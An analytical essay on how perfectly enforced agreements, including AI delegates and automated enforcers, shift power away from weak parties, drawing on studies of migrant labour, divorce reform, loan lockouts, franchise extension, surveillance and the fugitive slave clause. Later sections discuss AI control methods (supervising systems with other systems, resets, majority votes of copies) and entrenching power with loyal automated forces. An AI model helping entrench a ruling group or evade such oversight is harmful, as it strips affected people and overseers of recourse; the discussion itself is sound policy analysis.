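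The working paper mentions the economist Glen Weyl's argument that the old restrictions are desirable because migrants to the Gulf earn so much more than they could at home. If countries admit more migrants when employers can hold on to them, a worker in India may prefer a restrictive contract to none. The reform tests only part of this argument. Recruitment fell somewhat when workers became freer at the end of their contracts, but this does not show how far it would fall if they could leave at any time.

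### Divorce without the other spouse's consent

American divorce reforms gave each spouse a right to exit the marriage without the other's consent. Before these reforms, a person whose spouse refused a divorce had to prove fault in court, such as adultery or violence. Without that proof, she could move out, but she could not remarry or take a share of the couple's assets. California abolished the need for consent in 1969. In all, 36 states and the District of Columbia made this change at different times after the late 1960s.

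If bargaining were easy, the reforms would have changed who pays whom without changing how many marriages end. Under the old rule, a spouse who wanted to leave had to buy the other's consent, much as B had to pay A 35 units a year for its release from a perfectly enforced agreement. Under the new rule, a spouse who wants the marriage to continue has to offer the other enough to stay. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) reports that divorces rose only slightly, and for less than a decade. Any large effect on family life must therefore have come mainly from changes within marriages or in who married.

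Stevenson and Wolfers compared suicide rates from 1964 to 1996 in states that reformed their divorce laws early with rates in states that did so later or not at all. Over the twenty years after a reform, the suicide rate among women was on average 8 to 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the long-run reduction was 16 to 19 percent. The rate had not been falling in the reforming states before the law changed, and most of the decline was among women aged 25 to 65, the group that divorce law affects most. Men's suicide rate did not clearly change. When the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimates for women became slightly smaller and so imprecise that they were compatible with no effect.

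The evidence on domestic violence comes from household surveys in 1976 and 1985. The share of couples in which the husband had been violent during the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. This relative decline of about a third is too large for extra divorces to explain, so some couples who stayed together probably became less violent. Violence by wives seems to have fallen too. However, 31 of the reforming states had changed their divorce laws before the first survey, so the surveys could not measure violence there under the old rule. The surveys also covered only couples who still lived together.

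The number of women killed by their partners fell by about 10 percent, but this is weaker evidence because the decline may have begun before the reforms and was not statistically distinguishable from the change in other killings.

These results suggest that a right to leave can greatly improve a relationship that continues. But bargaining power shifts towards whichever spouse most wants to leave, and sometimes that is the richer one. A wife who depended on her husband's income and wanted to stay married lost her veto over the divorce, along with whatever he would have offered for her consent. Figures on suicide and violence don't measure that loss. Her loss corresponds to the case in the 100-unit example where A's outside option rises to 90 and B's share falls from 20 to 10.

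### Remote lockout in Uganda

Unlike a worker who leaves and is no longer paid, a borrower who stops paying keeps the money. In *Digital Collateral* (2024), Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram tested automated enforcement of loans in Uganda. A company had sold households solar systems on credit and could disable a system remotely when a customer fell behind. It offered these customers a new loan for school fees, with their solar system as security. If a borrower missed payments, her system stopped working until she resumed them, so the company did not have to visit the house or take the panel away.

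The trial offered customers, at random, either a loan with the lockout or the same loan without it. Another group accepted a loan with the lockout and then learned that the company would not use it. These borrowers had accepted the same offer as those who faced the lockout, so any difference in repayment between the two groups shows how the threat changed behaviour. Comparing the group spared the lockout with borrowers whose loans never had one shows whether the threat discouraged unreliable borrowers from applying.

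The lockout reduced the default rate by 19 percentage points and raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points. About two thirds of the improvement in repayment came from changed behaviour, and the rest from a different mix of borrowers. Households offered the secured loans enrolled more children in school and spent more on education than households without the offer, and the researchers found no damage to their finances. Automatic enforcement made it possible for these families to get a useful loan.

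Borrowers who intend to repay are charged more when others can default. Suppose a lender needs to get back 100 units on average for each loan of 100, and recovers nothing from those who default. If 30 percent default, it must collect about 143 from each of the others. If 11 percent default, it needs only about 112. A reliable borrower therefore pays about 30 units more at the higher default rate. If nobody is willing to pay 143, the lender stops offering the loan.

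This trial is the best direct evidence that automated enforcement can benefit a weaker party, but its conditions were favourable. The borrowers were existing customers with a record of repayment, and the loans were small and paid for something valuable. Because the trial compared loans on the same terms, it does not show what a lender with no competitors would charge once borrowers could no longer refuse to pay.

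The lockout also let borrowers default and accept a limited penalty. A family with a sudden medical bill could stop paying and live without electric light, while keeping its other property and income. The penalty could not exceed what the solar system was worth to the family. The systems that run the lithium lease would instead deduct what the small country owes from the next payment it receives, so it could not choose to default.

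### Debt tribunals in India

Indian banks used to wait many years for civil courts to rule on unpaid loans. Under a 1993 law, the government set up special tribunals that could decide large claims (at least one million rupees) much faster. The tribunals opened in different states at different times. *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement*, by Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal, Dilip Mookherjee and Sujata Visaria (2012), uses these differences in timing to compare firms before and after a tribunal became available. Large firms borrowed more after the reform, but small firms borrowed less.

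The usual argument for strict enforcement is that large and small firms can both borrow more, because both can make more credible promises to repay. But this assumes that banks can lend as much as borrowers want. Suppose instead that banks have only 100 units to lend. Under slow courts, a large firm can credibly promise to repay 60 units, and each of four small firms can promise to repay 10. Faster courts raise these limits to 90 for the large firm, which has many assets that a bank can seize, and to 11 for each small one. The firms now want to borrow 134 units, but the banks still have only 100. The interest rate rises until every firm borrows about a quarter less than it would like, which leaves 67 units for the large firm and about 8 for each small one. The small firms are worse off than they were under slow courts, even though their promises have become more credible.

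The small firms in this study were companies with published accounts, so they were much larger than a Ugandan household or a street trader. The study also measured how much firms borrowed rather than how well their owners lived. A small firm that borrowed less might have avoided a debt it could not repay. Still, the result seriously qualifies the Ugandan one, because a trial with a limited number of households can show how the new loans affect those who get them but would not detect a change in interest rates across the whole economy.

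How better enforcement affects weak parties in general depends on how much more their partners can offer. A rich state with plenty of capital might respond to AI enforcement by financing mines in many poor countries that it currently considers too risky. If capital is scarce, it might instead move its money to the countries that can pledge the most valuable assets, and the poorest countries would find it harder to borrow.

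### When the power to leave helps

Labour and credit differ mainly in who performs first. An employer pays for a month's work after receiving it, so a worker who leaves at the end of the month owes him little. Because a lender hands over the whole loan at the start, a borrower who defaults keeps whatever she hasn't repaid. The Emirati employers were closer to lenders than most employers are, because they had paid to recruit workers from abroad and bring them to the country. This may partly explain why they hired fewer new workers from abroad once workers could leave for a competitor.

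The weaker party must also have a better alternative to leave for. Workers in the Emirates benefited from their new right to change employers because other firms wanted to hire them. If one company had owned every construction site in the country, that right would have been worthless. For the same reason, the small country's threat to leave the lithium lease would work in year forty but not in year one.

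The stronger party must also be able to make a concession and still gain from the relationship. A firm that pays a worker 56 percent of the value he adds can raise his pay considerably and still gain from employing him. A lender that barely breaks even has no room to improve its terms, so if borrowers threaten to default, it can only lend less or charge more.

The lithium lease satisfies these conditions at some times and not at others. Suppose the neighbour spends 100 units on the initial payment and the mine, and then earns 10 units a year. If it expected the small country to take over the mine after five years, it would get back only 50 units and would not sign. After twenty years it has received 200 units, and a takeover would only cut short its profits. (Interest would delay the point at which it recovers its costs, but a profitable mine would still reach it.) The power to break the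 lease therefore hurts the small country at signing, when it needs the money, and helps it decades later, so strict enforcement can both help and harm the same weak party.

A similar division exists between people who already have an agreement and people who want one. A new right to leave helps migrants who are already in the country, but it may leave those still waiting to be hired somewhat worse off. A government that has just signed an unfair lease and one still looking for an investor could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to make such leases easier to break.

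### What a bound delegate could no longer do

How much of this power an AI delegate would keep depends on how the agreement binds it. Some designs prevent a breach altogether, as when a treaty-following agent refuses to carry one out. Others allow a breach and then penalize it, as the Ugandan lockout does.

| Act | If the delegate cannot breach | If it can breach and pay a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
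| Leaving before the term ends, as British workers did | Impossible | Possible, and worthwhile if the gain exceeds the penalty |
| Changing partners after the term ends, as workers in the Emirates could from 2011 | Possible | Possible |
| Ending an open-ended agreement alone, as American spouses could after the reforms | Possible only if the terms allow it | Possible, at the cost of the penalty |
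| Stopping repayment, as Ugandan borrowers could | Impossible | Possible, for as long as the borrower accepts the lockout |

Under perfect enforcement, even a delegate that could pay the penalty for breaking an agreement would never find it worthwhile to do so. Threats would also stop working. The Emirati employers raised pay for many workers who stayed, because those workers could now move. But if the neighbour can verify that the small country's delegate will never withhold ore, it has no reason to heed a warning that the delegate might.

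A weaker party can also resist by quietly doing less than it promised. A badly treated worker can slow down, and a government can delay an inspection or interpret a clause in its own favour. Such acts put some pressure on the stronger party without openly breaking the agreement. A delegate that follows the terms exactly, under an enforcer that measures every delivery, could not use them. Even if the government bypassed its delegate, the scales and port equipment would still enforce the lithium lease.

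Changing the law might not help either. Parliament and the American states gave people new ways out of existing agreements, including marriages begun under the old rules, but no legislature can do this for two sovereign states. The small country's delegate could only wait for the contract to expire and then look for a better partner, an option that workers in the Emirates gained in 2011. Those workers had to wait three years at most, while the small country in year forty has to wait another twenty.

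## Revolt and the threat of revolt

Most people who live under an agreement never signed it, so they cannot withdraw from it or ask for new terms, but they can revolt. Rulers who feared revolt have sometimes made large concessions, including granting the right to vote. A well-known economic model explains why they conceded votes instead of money, and implies that they might have kept their power if they could have made an unbreakable promise.

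### Why the rich gave up votes

Britain's Parliament, which a small minority elected, extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, with a heavier burden on the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite agreed to a change likely to cost it so much because it feared a revolution and had no other believable way to promise the poor a larger share.

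In their model, a rich elite governs and a poor majority can revolt only in years when conditions favour it. At the start of each year, everyone learns whether the poor can revolt. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and decides how much to transfer to the poor, who then revolt or stay quiet. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. If the poor get the vote, they set the transfers themselves from then on, because they are the majority.

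Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which the poor get 20. The elite can transfer at most 30 more to them, because at higher tax rates the rich would move their wealth into activities the state cannot tax. A revolt would destroy 60 percent of the economy and leave the poor with the remaining 40 units a year. The poor would therefore rather revolt than live on 20, but they would not revolt if they received the maximum transfer, which would give them 50.

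The elite could offer 30 units in a year when the poor can revolt, but it would stop paying once the danger had passed, and the poor know this. Let q be the chance that they can revolt in any given year, and β the value today of a unit they will receive next year. Payments that stop whenever the threat does will prevent a revolt only if

20 + 30 × [1 − β(1 − q)] ≥ 40.

The left side is the steady yearly income that the poor would value as much as these irregular payments. If β is 0.9 and the poor can revolt in one year out of ten, that income is 25.7 units, so they would revolt rather than take the money. The elite then has to give them the vote, which gets the poor 50 units a year and leaves the elite with 50, instead of the nothing it would have after a revolt. Payments alone are enough if the poor can revolt in at least 63 percent of years, because the payments then rarely stop.

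A poor majority that can often revolt is therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while its elite kept control. German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled the rural vote and parliament could not appoint ministers. The elites of Britain and France faced weaker socialist movements and shared more power.

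The 63 percent threshold is not exact, because the poor might accept one year's payment and wait, hoping to get the vote the next time they can revolt. In the example, if they can revolt in one year out of ten, waiting is worth about 37 units a year, which is still less than a revolt is worth. If they can revolt more often than about one year in seven, waiting becomes the better choice, and the elite may be able to put off giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the proposition that contains the threshold, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction.

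The model also assumes that the elite cannot take votes back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed political parties, but they acknowledge that coups happen. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850. Louis Napoleon overthrew the republic in a coup in 1851.

### Buying peace with an unbreakable promise

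The rich in this example give up power only because nobody would believe their promise to keep paying. If an enforcer could hold them to it, they could promise 20 units a year forever. The poor would then get as much as they would from a revolt, so they would have no reason to start one.

| Outcome | Poor, units a year | Rich, units a year | Who governs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No transfers | 20 | 80 | The rich |
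| Revolt | 40 | 0 | The poor |
| Votes | 50 | 50 | The poor majority |
| Perfectly enforced transfers | 40 | 60 | The rich |

Perfect enforcement therefore saves the rich 10 units a year and lets them stay in power. The poor might get slightly more than 40 by bargaining hard, since the rich would pay up to 30 units a year rather than extend the vote.

Some governments have similarly redistributed land, which is harder to take back than a yearly payment. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, because they feared a revolution encouraged by communist China. Both countries were fairly equal afterwards, and neither became a democracy until much later. Indonesia's rulers also spent heavily on the poor after 1965, inequality fell, and their regime lasted for decades. These cases illustrate the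 model but don't test it, and American support during the Cold War could help explain why democracy came late.

Poor people who accept enforced transfers lose more than the 10 units, because a vote also lets them respond to events that nobody foresaw. If the economy doubles over thirty years, the poor get 100 units out of 200 under democracy. Without the vote, they earn 40 from their own work and property and receive the fixed transfer of 20, for a total of 60. A promise of 20 percent of total output would raise that total to 80, so better drafting helps. But an elite that pays everything it owes could still close the schools in poor districts or send only poor men to war, if the promise does not mention these things.

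The great advantage of enforced transfers is that they continue after the threat of revolt has gone. An elite that no longer fears revolt might take back the vote, as France's did in 1850, but it could not stop the transfers. Poor people who expect AI surveillance to make revolt impossible within a few years could therefore reasonably prefer the transfers to a vote that might not last. An enforced right to vote would be better still for them, but a rich elite would offer it only if the poor refused to settle for money. Either promise needs an enforcer that can act against the current government, even if that government paid for the enforcer and controls the soldiers who guard it.

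### The Swing riots and the Great Reform Act

The first of Britain's reforms is the best test of whether fear of revolt wins concessions. On 3 August 1830, farm labourers rioted in Sevenoaks, Kent. Over the next few months, labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks and farmhouses and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. These became known as the Swing riots, after the fictitious Captain Swing, whose name the labourers signed on their threatening letters.

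A Whig government came to power that November and proposed to give the vote to more property owners and parliamentary seats to the growing industrial cities. The House of Commons approved the bill in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election to seek a safer majority, and it was in effect a referendum on reform.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared how well the Whigs and their Radical allies did in 1831, allowing for how each constituency had voted before the riots. Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. Their average share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, and on this estimate the riots explain about 5 points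 of the increase. (Aidt and Franck describe this as about half, but it is closer to two fifths.)

Riots might have been more common in places that were turning towards reform anyway. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots spread along the main roads from Sevenoaks, so a constituency's travel time from the village partly determined how many riots it experienced. This method produces an effect about five times as large, which would more than explain the entire increase. The estimates differ so much that the size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence that there was one is fairly strong. The riots do not predict how the same constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831.

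The labourers gained no votes. The Great Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, but only to between 4 and 6 percent of the English population, and the new voters were better-off people who owned or rented property of a certain value. Aidt and Franck suggest that existing voters feared that radical leaders and discontented members of the middle class would join forces with the rioters, and hoped that a limited reform would prevent this. Meanwhile, the government sent troops against the labourers, and courts in some counties punished them harshly.

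It is less clear how much fear of revolution influenced the politicians who passed the Act. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey as wanting reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution", but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret him. Grey and the other Whig leaders had favoured limited reform long before the riots. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the Commons vote of March 1831 and found that urban violence influenced members somewhat but rural violence did not. Peaceful campaigning mattered too, and some members supported the bill because their counties would gain seats.

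Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats led to reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa as well as in Britain. But Treisman (2020) argues in *Democracy by Mistake* that rulers have often brought about democracy through their own errors. If so, AI could protect an elite by giving it better advice, even if the poor remained as able to revolt as before.

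### Facial recognition and protest in China

Many people who would join a revolt stay at home because they think few others will turn out. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why small incidents can set off large uprisings. His explanation fits the Swing riots, which spread as labourers saw others rioting or heard about it from travellers. Police who could identify the first participants in such an uprising might stop it early, before thousands more joined.

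In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues looked for such an effect in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases from facial-recognition companies. The records include an order by a police department in Heilongjiang province for a system that would cover at least 30 million people. Local governments bought more facial recognition for public security and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

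Measuring whether these purchases reduced unrest is difficult because the places where people were most likely to protest bought the most. The researchers therefore looked at weather conditions that make unrest more likely, and found that these conditions caused less unrest in areas where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from some general feature of technologically advanced places.

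The data are limited because they come from news reports in a country that censors its media. Beraja and colleagues argue that the authorities generally do not censor news of local unrest, and they found similar levels of unrest in another source. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Most of the events they counted were far less serious than a revolt, so the study shows that surveillance can discourage protest but not that it could stop a revolution. Other research finds that social media has helped protest movements in many countries, so new technology does not always favour governments.

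Surveillance may also become cheaper as governments use it. Two years after winning a contract from police in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers. They were about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that wants to prevent revolts can therefore increasingly buy surveillance technology from abroad.

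The effect on concessions depends on whether surveillance makes revolts rarer or less rewarding. If the poor in the earlier example can revolt in one year out of twenty instead of one in ten, they will wait longer for the vote, but the elite will still have to grant it eventually. Suppose instead that surveillance leaves the chance at one in ten but lowers the value of a revolt from 40 units a year to 25, because the police can break up the rebels' organisation. The irregular payments, which are worth up to 25.7 units, are then enough to prevent a revolt. The poor get about 26 extra units in one year out of ten and never get the vote. If the value of a revolt falls below 20, the elite does not have to offer the poor anything.

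### Rulers who need no human supporters

Beraja and colleagues also found that police agencies with more facial recognition hired fewer new staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Repression has always depended on the people who carry it out. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on demonstrators and joined them, and the Russian monarchy fell within days. Any government that relies on force to uphold an agreement has to consider whether its soldiers and officials, who may have relatives in the crowd, will obey.

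AI could remove this dependence. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that institutions today can delegate tasks only to people, whose goals often differ from those of whoever gives the orders. With AGI, an institution could automate every task its survival depends on. If it also dominated the economy, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its human opponents, and watch those opponents closely enough to stop them from acquiring dangerous weapons or building a rival power. Strikes would also be much less effective if machines did most of the work.

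AI systems might also change their minds, as the soldiers in Petrograd did. Forethought suggests several ways to prevent this. An institution could have other systems supervise its AI systems. For a difficult decision, it could consult many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. It could also regularly reset its systems to a thoroughly tested version, so that an automated garrison, unlike a human one, could start each morning with no memory of the crowd it had faced all week.

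These are claims about what AGI would make feasible. Forethought acknowledges that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another, and expects that failing to solve this problem could put AI systems with the wrong goals in charge. Its strongest conclusions apply to an institution without serious military or economic rivals, which most governments have. But even partial automation could make a government harder to overthrow. If machines could do the work of nine tenths of its soldiers, it would have to keep only the remaining tenth loyal, and it could choose them carefully and pay them well.

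Like treaty-following agents, automated forces could refuse certain orders, such as to fire on unarmed civilians. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers' consciences used to provide, perhaps more reliably, since human soldiers have often obeyed such orders. But the protection would last only while the government could not retrain or replace the agents.

### Divided control, foreign powers and failed revolts

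A government may not fully control its automated forces. Different ministries or regions might run them, and the companies that maintain them might be able to switch them off. If rival factions each control some of these forces, the poor could benefit from the rivalry. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss an alternative explanation for the extension of the vote, in which factions within the elite extended it because they wanted new supporters. But factions with automated armies would have less need for supporters who can fight, so the poor would benefit mainly where elections still decided which faction governed.

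Foreign powers could also weaken a government that its own people could not overthrow. France's defeat by Prussia in 1870 led to unrest and a new republic, and Germany became a full democracy in 1919 after its armies collapsed. Automated forces can lose wars too. But a foreign power may prefer to protect the existing government. In the lithium case, the neighbour would have a strong reason to help a government that honoured the lease, and it could send machines without risking its soldiers' lives.

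Losing the ability to revolt might also harm poor people less than famous successful revolts suggest. In the model, revolts always succeed, but many real ones have failed. After the revolutions of 1848, nearly all German states gave their people a larger part in government, but a three-class voting system and other restrictions soon reversed much of this gain. If a revolt in the earlier example succeeded only half of the time and left the poor with 5 units a year when it failed, it would give them 22.5 units a year on average, hardly more than the 20 they already have. The elite could prevent it by giving the poor about 13 extra units in each year when a revolt was possible, and would not have to extend the vote. In such a society, AI that made revolt impossible would take away a small yearly benefit from the poor and might save many lives.

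The poor stand to lose much more from being unable to revolt when a revolt would probably succeed. In the original example, the ability to revolt raises their income from 20 units to 50 without any revolt taking place. People can therefore be worse off even if violence falls, because they also lose the concessions they would have won.

An agreement between states is harder to change by revolt, because overthrowing one government leaves the other in power. Suppose the people of the small country remove their government in year forty of the lithium lease, and the new leaders renounce it. They control the land around the mine and could block the road to the port. But the neighbour's systems would stop the royalty payments, and the loading equipment would still not load any other buyer's ships. The new government would have to make the lease burdensome for the neighbour. The Panamanian riots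 of 1964 did this to the United States over the canal treaty, without threatening it with defeat. Automated guards would make this harder, since the neighbour would have no soldiers at the mine for the rebels to kill or win over.

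## Decay of enforcement

The equipment that loads the neighbour's lithium ships could outlast a revolution in the small country. But someone would have to maintain it and apply the terms for sixty years. Many agreements have lapsed sooner because their enforcers died, gave up or ran out of money.

### How enforcement wears out

Enforcers die or leave office, and their successors may care less about the terms. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer if people did not age, which implies that most lost power for other reasons.

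Officials and juries can become unwilling to apply a rule. In eighteenth-century England, where theft above a certain value carried the death penalty, juries often declared that the stolen goods were worth slightly less than that.

Enforcement can also come to cost more than it gains. In the 100-unit example, A gets 80 units from the agreement and could get 50 elsewhere, so it gains 30 by holding B to the terms. If guards and inspectors cost more than 30, A does better by releasing B from the agreement.

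Courts can change what a text requires without changing its words. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) gives the example of American judges, who have filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century constitution to suit modern life.

An outside event such as a lost war can remove the enforcing power. Elkins and colleagues suspect that constitutions written under foreign occupation are less stable because the occupying army eventually leaves. Japan, however, has kept the constitution it adopted under American occupation in 1946.

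### How long constitutions last

Researchers have measured the lifespans of constitutions more carefully than those of most other agreements. Like treaties between states, constitutions have no outside guarantor to enforce them. In Elkins and colleagues' account, a constitution holds because citizens and officials can tell from its text when a ruler has broken the rules, so each can expect others to join in resisting. Someone who resists alone usually fails and suffers for it.

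A study of 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006, 192 of them still in force, found an average lifespan of 17 years. An estimated half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19 percent reach 50, so a sixty-year lease that ran its full term would outlive most of them. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the halfway point at 19 years. A new constitution usually differs a good deal from the one it replaces. Across 92 features, the two correlate at 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after amendment. The figures may overstate how long enforcement lasts, because a constitution that everyone ignores still counts as in force until someone formally replaces or suspends it.

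Researchers disagree about whether constitutions are lasting longer. The 2007 paper found an average lifespan of 21 years up to the First World War and only 12 since. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, found that constitutions have lasted longer since the Second World War in most of the countries he compared. France's 13 constitutions before 1945 lasted about 12 years on average, and its two since then have averaged almost 40. Both findings could be right, because Jones covered Western Europe, North America, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania but not Africa, where the 2007 paper found an average of only ten years.

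Flexible constitutions last much longer than rigid ones. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how easy it was to amend. One that is fairly easy to amend has a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that is fairly hard. They argue that an ambitious ruler who can amend a constitution has less reason to replace it. President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil could not stand for re-election in 1938 under the constitution of 1934, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina who wanted another term had their constitutions amended, and the rest of the text survived. Flexibility in these two cases helped the most powerful person in the country, so it does not guarantee that revision will favour the weak.

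### The fugitive slave clause

A clause in the United States Constitution provided that people who escaped from slavery in one state to another "shall be delivered up on Claim of the Party" to whom their labour was due (quoted in Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*). Slaveholders later claimed that Southern delegates would have walked out of the constitutional convention without this clause. If so, the Northern states accepted it under pressure. The people it returned to slavery had no part in the agreement.

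The Fugitive Slave Clause did not specify who had to hand over people who had escaped slavery, and *The Fugitive Slave Clause and the Antebellum Constitution* (2012) counts its interpretation among the longest constitutional controversies of the period. A federal law of 1793 left most of the enforcement to the Northern states, several of which passed "personal liberty laws" that obstructed it. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Personal Liberty Laws*, these laws treated the removal of any person from the state as kidnapping, and some forbade state officers to issue the certificates that slaveholders needed. In 1842 the Supreme Court struck down many such laws in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*, but it also ruled that the federal government was responsible for enforcing the 1793 law. Northern states responded by barring their officers from helping and closing their jails to slave catchers,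 so a ruling in the slaveholders' favour weakened enforcement.

By 1850 the North was also growing faster than the South. The admission of California as a free state ended the balance in the Senate that had let the South block hostile laws, and the South obtained a stricter Fugitive Slave Act in the same compromise. *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* (Hummel and Weingast, 2006) disputes the common view that this act was mainly symbolic. Few enslaved people escaped, but Hummel and Weingast estimate that a man of prime working age in Delaware had about a 5 percent chance of escaping each year. They also interpret the act as a test of the South's Northern allies. Northern politicians could promise to admit another slave state later, but no Congress can bind a future one, so the South made its allies vote for a law that their own voters hated to find out whether it could still rely on them.

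The act put federal commissioners in charge of hearings and barred the accused from testifying. A commissioner earned 10 dollars for sending a person into slavery and 5 for releasing them. Wingert (2023), in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, identified 135 people whom federal authorities arrested under the act, of whom they returned 107. Historians had taken a similarly high rate of return as evidence that commissioners enforced the law faithfully. But between 1,000 and 3,000 people escaped to the North each year, so these returns amounted to about 1 percent of them at most. (The count leaves out people whom slaveholders seized without going to a commissioner.)

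The main reason was a shortage of willing officials. One of the act's sponsors had wanted up to three commissioners in every Northern county, but only about forty handled any cases during the decade. Most were part-time lawyers or aspiring politicians who had to live among their neighbours. In Columbus, Ohio, Phineas Wilcox told two slaveholders to seize the people they were after without his help, then locked his office and galloped out of town. Two unusually eager commissioners in Pennsylvania accounted for almost 40 percent of all returns by the end of 1854. One, Richard McAllister, resigned after losing his law practice and his standing in his church. The other, Edward Ingraham, died, and most enforcement moved to Cincinnati.

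Opponents also made each case expensive. Black activists watched the federal offices and alerted lawyers, who appeared for about two thirds of the accused and demanded time to find witnesses. One Virginia slaveholder spent $1,450 to recover two people, whom he then sold for $1,500. At least 18 slaveholders faced charges of kidnapping, false imprisonment or assault in state and local courts. Most of these cases failed, but the slaveholders still had to pay for their defense.

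### Did the stricter law break the settlement?

The 1850 act did have some of its intended effect. Lennon (2016), in *Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, estimates that it raised the price of enslaved people in the northernmost slave states by up to 35 percent relative to states further south. Under Hummel and Weingast's formula for how the risk of escape affected prices, a drop in the yearly risk from 5 percent to about 1.5 percent would produce a 35 percent increase. Lennon also found fewer newspaper advertisements for runaways and smaller rewards. These declines probably don't mean that slaveholders had given up on recovering people, since that should have lowered prices.

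The act was nevertheless supposed to preserve the union, and it helped to destroy it. Many historians think it turned previously indifferent Northerners against slavery. Wingert adds that it disillusioned slaveholders, who had obtained almost everything they asked for in Washington, yet could still be defeated by a commissioner in Ohio who left town. Many concluded that slavery was safe only under a government that left no room for local dissent, and the Southern states complained about fugitives in their declarations of secession. The party the clause favoured therefore left the agreement. The rise of the Republican Party and the dispute over slavery in the western territories also drove secession. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, which left the clause with nothing to enforce.

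An automated commissioner would have had no law practice to lose and could have decided a case in seconds at almost no cost, so slaveholders would have had little reason to doubt federal protection. Northerners would probably have been angrier, since machines might have returned thousands of people a year. The effect of that anger would have depended on what Northerners still controlled. They could have repealed the Fugitive Slave Act with ordinary majorities in Congress and a willing president, and their growing population made that more likely every year. But changing the Constitution's fugitive slave clause required the consent of three quarters of the states, and slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 states in 1860. If the machines had enforced the clause regardless of what Congress did, Northerners would have had to secede or fight.

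The case is therefore good evidence that stricter rules can break a settlement when the people who have to carry them out hate them. It is much weaker evidence about enforcers that need no local help, though resistance could still work against those if they depended on electricity, repairs or buildings in hostile territory.

### Keeping an enforcer's aims unchanged

A machine that replaced the commissioners would not die or resign, but its aims might change over the years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could largely prevent this by storing the aims exactly, keeping many copies, resetting its AI systems and letting copies vote.

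A written treaty preserves its words but little of what its drafters meant by them. An AI system could preserve much more, because the drafters could discuss hundreds of hypothetical cases with it before storing it. Error correction then keeps the stored system unchanged. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every bit and accepts the value that at least two share. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of flipping between checks, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000.

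That calculation assumes errors are independent, but a fire in a data centre would destroy all five copies at once. The remedy is to keep complete copies in many distant places and replace any that fail. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all. For a treaty, deliberate action is the greater danger, because each government can reach the copies on its own territory. Each side would want enough copies in places the other could not reach.

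An AI enforcer has to learn about new companies, weapons and technologies, and it can change as it learns, even if its original version is stored exactly. Resetting it to that version undoes any change. For a difficult decision, an institution could start a fresh copy, tell it only the facts it needs, and ask for a ruling. MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Resets suit tasks that need little background. A system that needs months of accumulated knowledge cannot be reset every day, so other systems that have learned less would have to supervise and retest it.

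Majority votes protect against changes that affect copies at random. If nine copies judge a case independently and each is wrong one time in ten, most of them will be wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000. But copies of one system share its weaknesses. If the original misreads a clause, all nine may misread it the same way and vote unanimously for the wrong outcome.

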